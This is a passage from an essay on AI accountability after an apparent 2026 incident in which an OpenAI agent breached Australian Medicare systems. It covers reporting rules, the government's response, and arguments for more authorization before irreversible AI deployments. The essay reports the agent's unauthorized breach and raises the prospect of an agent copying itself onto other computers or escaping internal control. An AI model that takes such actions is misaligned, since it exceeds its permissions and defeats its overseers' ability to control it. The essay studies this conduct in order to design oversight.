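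The clocks would have helped least, because they time whole generations of models and this was a single run. Requiring OpenAI to review serious incidents before training its next model would have given it a reason to look faster, but only once it knew there was something to look for. None of the three measures sets a deadline for telling the victim, which is what Australia most needed during those last 29 days. The paper leaves compulsory reporting to later legislation.

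Australia is now planning that legislation. A government review recommended that ministers consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations and wants a regulator that can penalise companies for reporting late or refusing independent checks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government may also make it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent one's own AI model from causing harm.

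All of Bovens's stages took place to some degree. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confronted Altman by telephone. OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee (SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026)). Consequences were the weakest stage, because it isn't clear that the company broke any Australian law (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)). Officials had to close the portal and move its data to safer systems. Under Weil's scheme, the government could perhaps have sued for that modest cost and asked a court to add a large penalty for the danger.

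The government hasn't been very accountable either. It published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so Australians can't tell why their own security agencies missed the breach and learned of it only from OpenAI.

Albanese called the direct effects minor. Australia could take two months to question the company and plan new rules because the agent had only taken some unimportant statistics. If it had been copying itself onto other computers, a reporting deadline would have mattered much less than a supervisor who could have kept it off the internet.

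### Irreversible decisions need stronger authorization

Nearly every American state with the death penalty gives death sentences an automatic appeal, which ordinary prison sentences don't get. Prison can also be a terrible injustice, but a court can still release a prisoner, while it can't reverse an execution. The same principle suggests that the harder a decision about AI is to undo, the more authorization it should need.

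Economists have another argument for caution, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out in 1974 for the development of wild land. Suppose deploying a system has a 90% chance of being worth 10 units and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Deploying it now is worth 4 on average, which is better than never deploying it. But suppose the company could learn which kind of system it has by waiting a year, and that the delay would reduce the value by 1 unit either way. It could then deploy a good system and shelve a bad one, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8, on average, twice as much as deploying now. If nobody learned anything during the year, waiting would be worth only 3, so the argument supports a pause only if people use it to learn.

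Those who pause can usually still deploy later, but a deployment may be impossible to undo. A company can never recall a model's weights once it has published them. It can switch off a chatbot within minutes, as Anthropic did in June, though this gets harder each year if hospitals and power companies come to depend on the chatbot. A company that runs a system like Agent-4 internally can switch it off only as long as the system hasn't escaped.

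One objection is that delay also causes irreversible losses. Tens of millions of people die every year, and a cure that arrives in 2030 cannot help someone who died in 2029. A careful company that pauses may also permanently lose its lead to a careless one. If the careless company then deploys first, it will make the irreversible decision despite being less fit to do so.

How strong the point about rivals is depends on a few numbers. Suppose a launch now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a pause would lower that to 5%, and a rival's system carries a 20% risk. Whoever launches first settles the matter. If r is the chance that the rival launches during the pause, pausing lowers the overall risk when

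r × 20% + (1 − r) × 5% < 10%,

which means that r must be below one third. If the rival's system carried the same 10% risk as launching now, pausing would lower the risk unless the rival was certain to launch first. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on the rival being more dangerous, and almost every company believes that about its rivals. Someone outside the company should make the estimate.

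The point about lost lives is harder to answer, because people who die waiting can't be brought back when a pause ends. But if a pause turns out to be a mistake, the survivors can use what they have learned to end it earlier, whereas nobody can correct anything after an extinction. That is a good reason to require less authorization for a short pause than for a dangerous deployment. A ban that lasted for decades, however, would deprive a whole generation of whatever AI could have done for it, so a government that wanted one should need the same broad approval as for a dangerous deployment.

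### People who cannot complain yet

Future generations have the most at stake in an irreversible decision, but they can't hold the deciders to account. Unless the decision prevents them from existing, they will be able to read the records and judge the deciders, but by then the deciders will be dead and can't be questioned or punished.

Some countries have appointed officials to speak for future generations. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can make recommendations to public bodies, which must publish a response. Israel's parliament created a stronger post in 2001, whose holder could delay bills by asking for time to examine them. When his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post. Living people can always dismiss such an official if he gets in their way, and future generations can't defend him, or remove him if he is useless.

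Leaving later generations something they can change is more reliable. French law requires the country's planned underground store for nuclear waste to stay reversible for at least 100 years, so that people not yet born can alter the plan or remove the waste. An AI company can keep its decisions partly reversible by keeping a dangerous model's weights private and making sure its customers could manage without the model.
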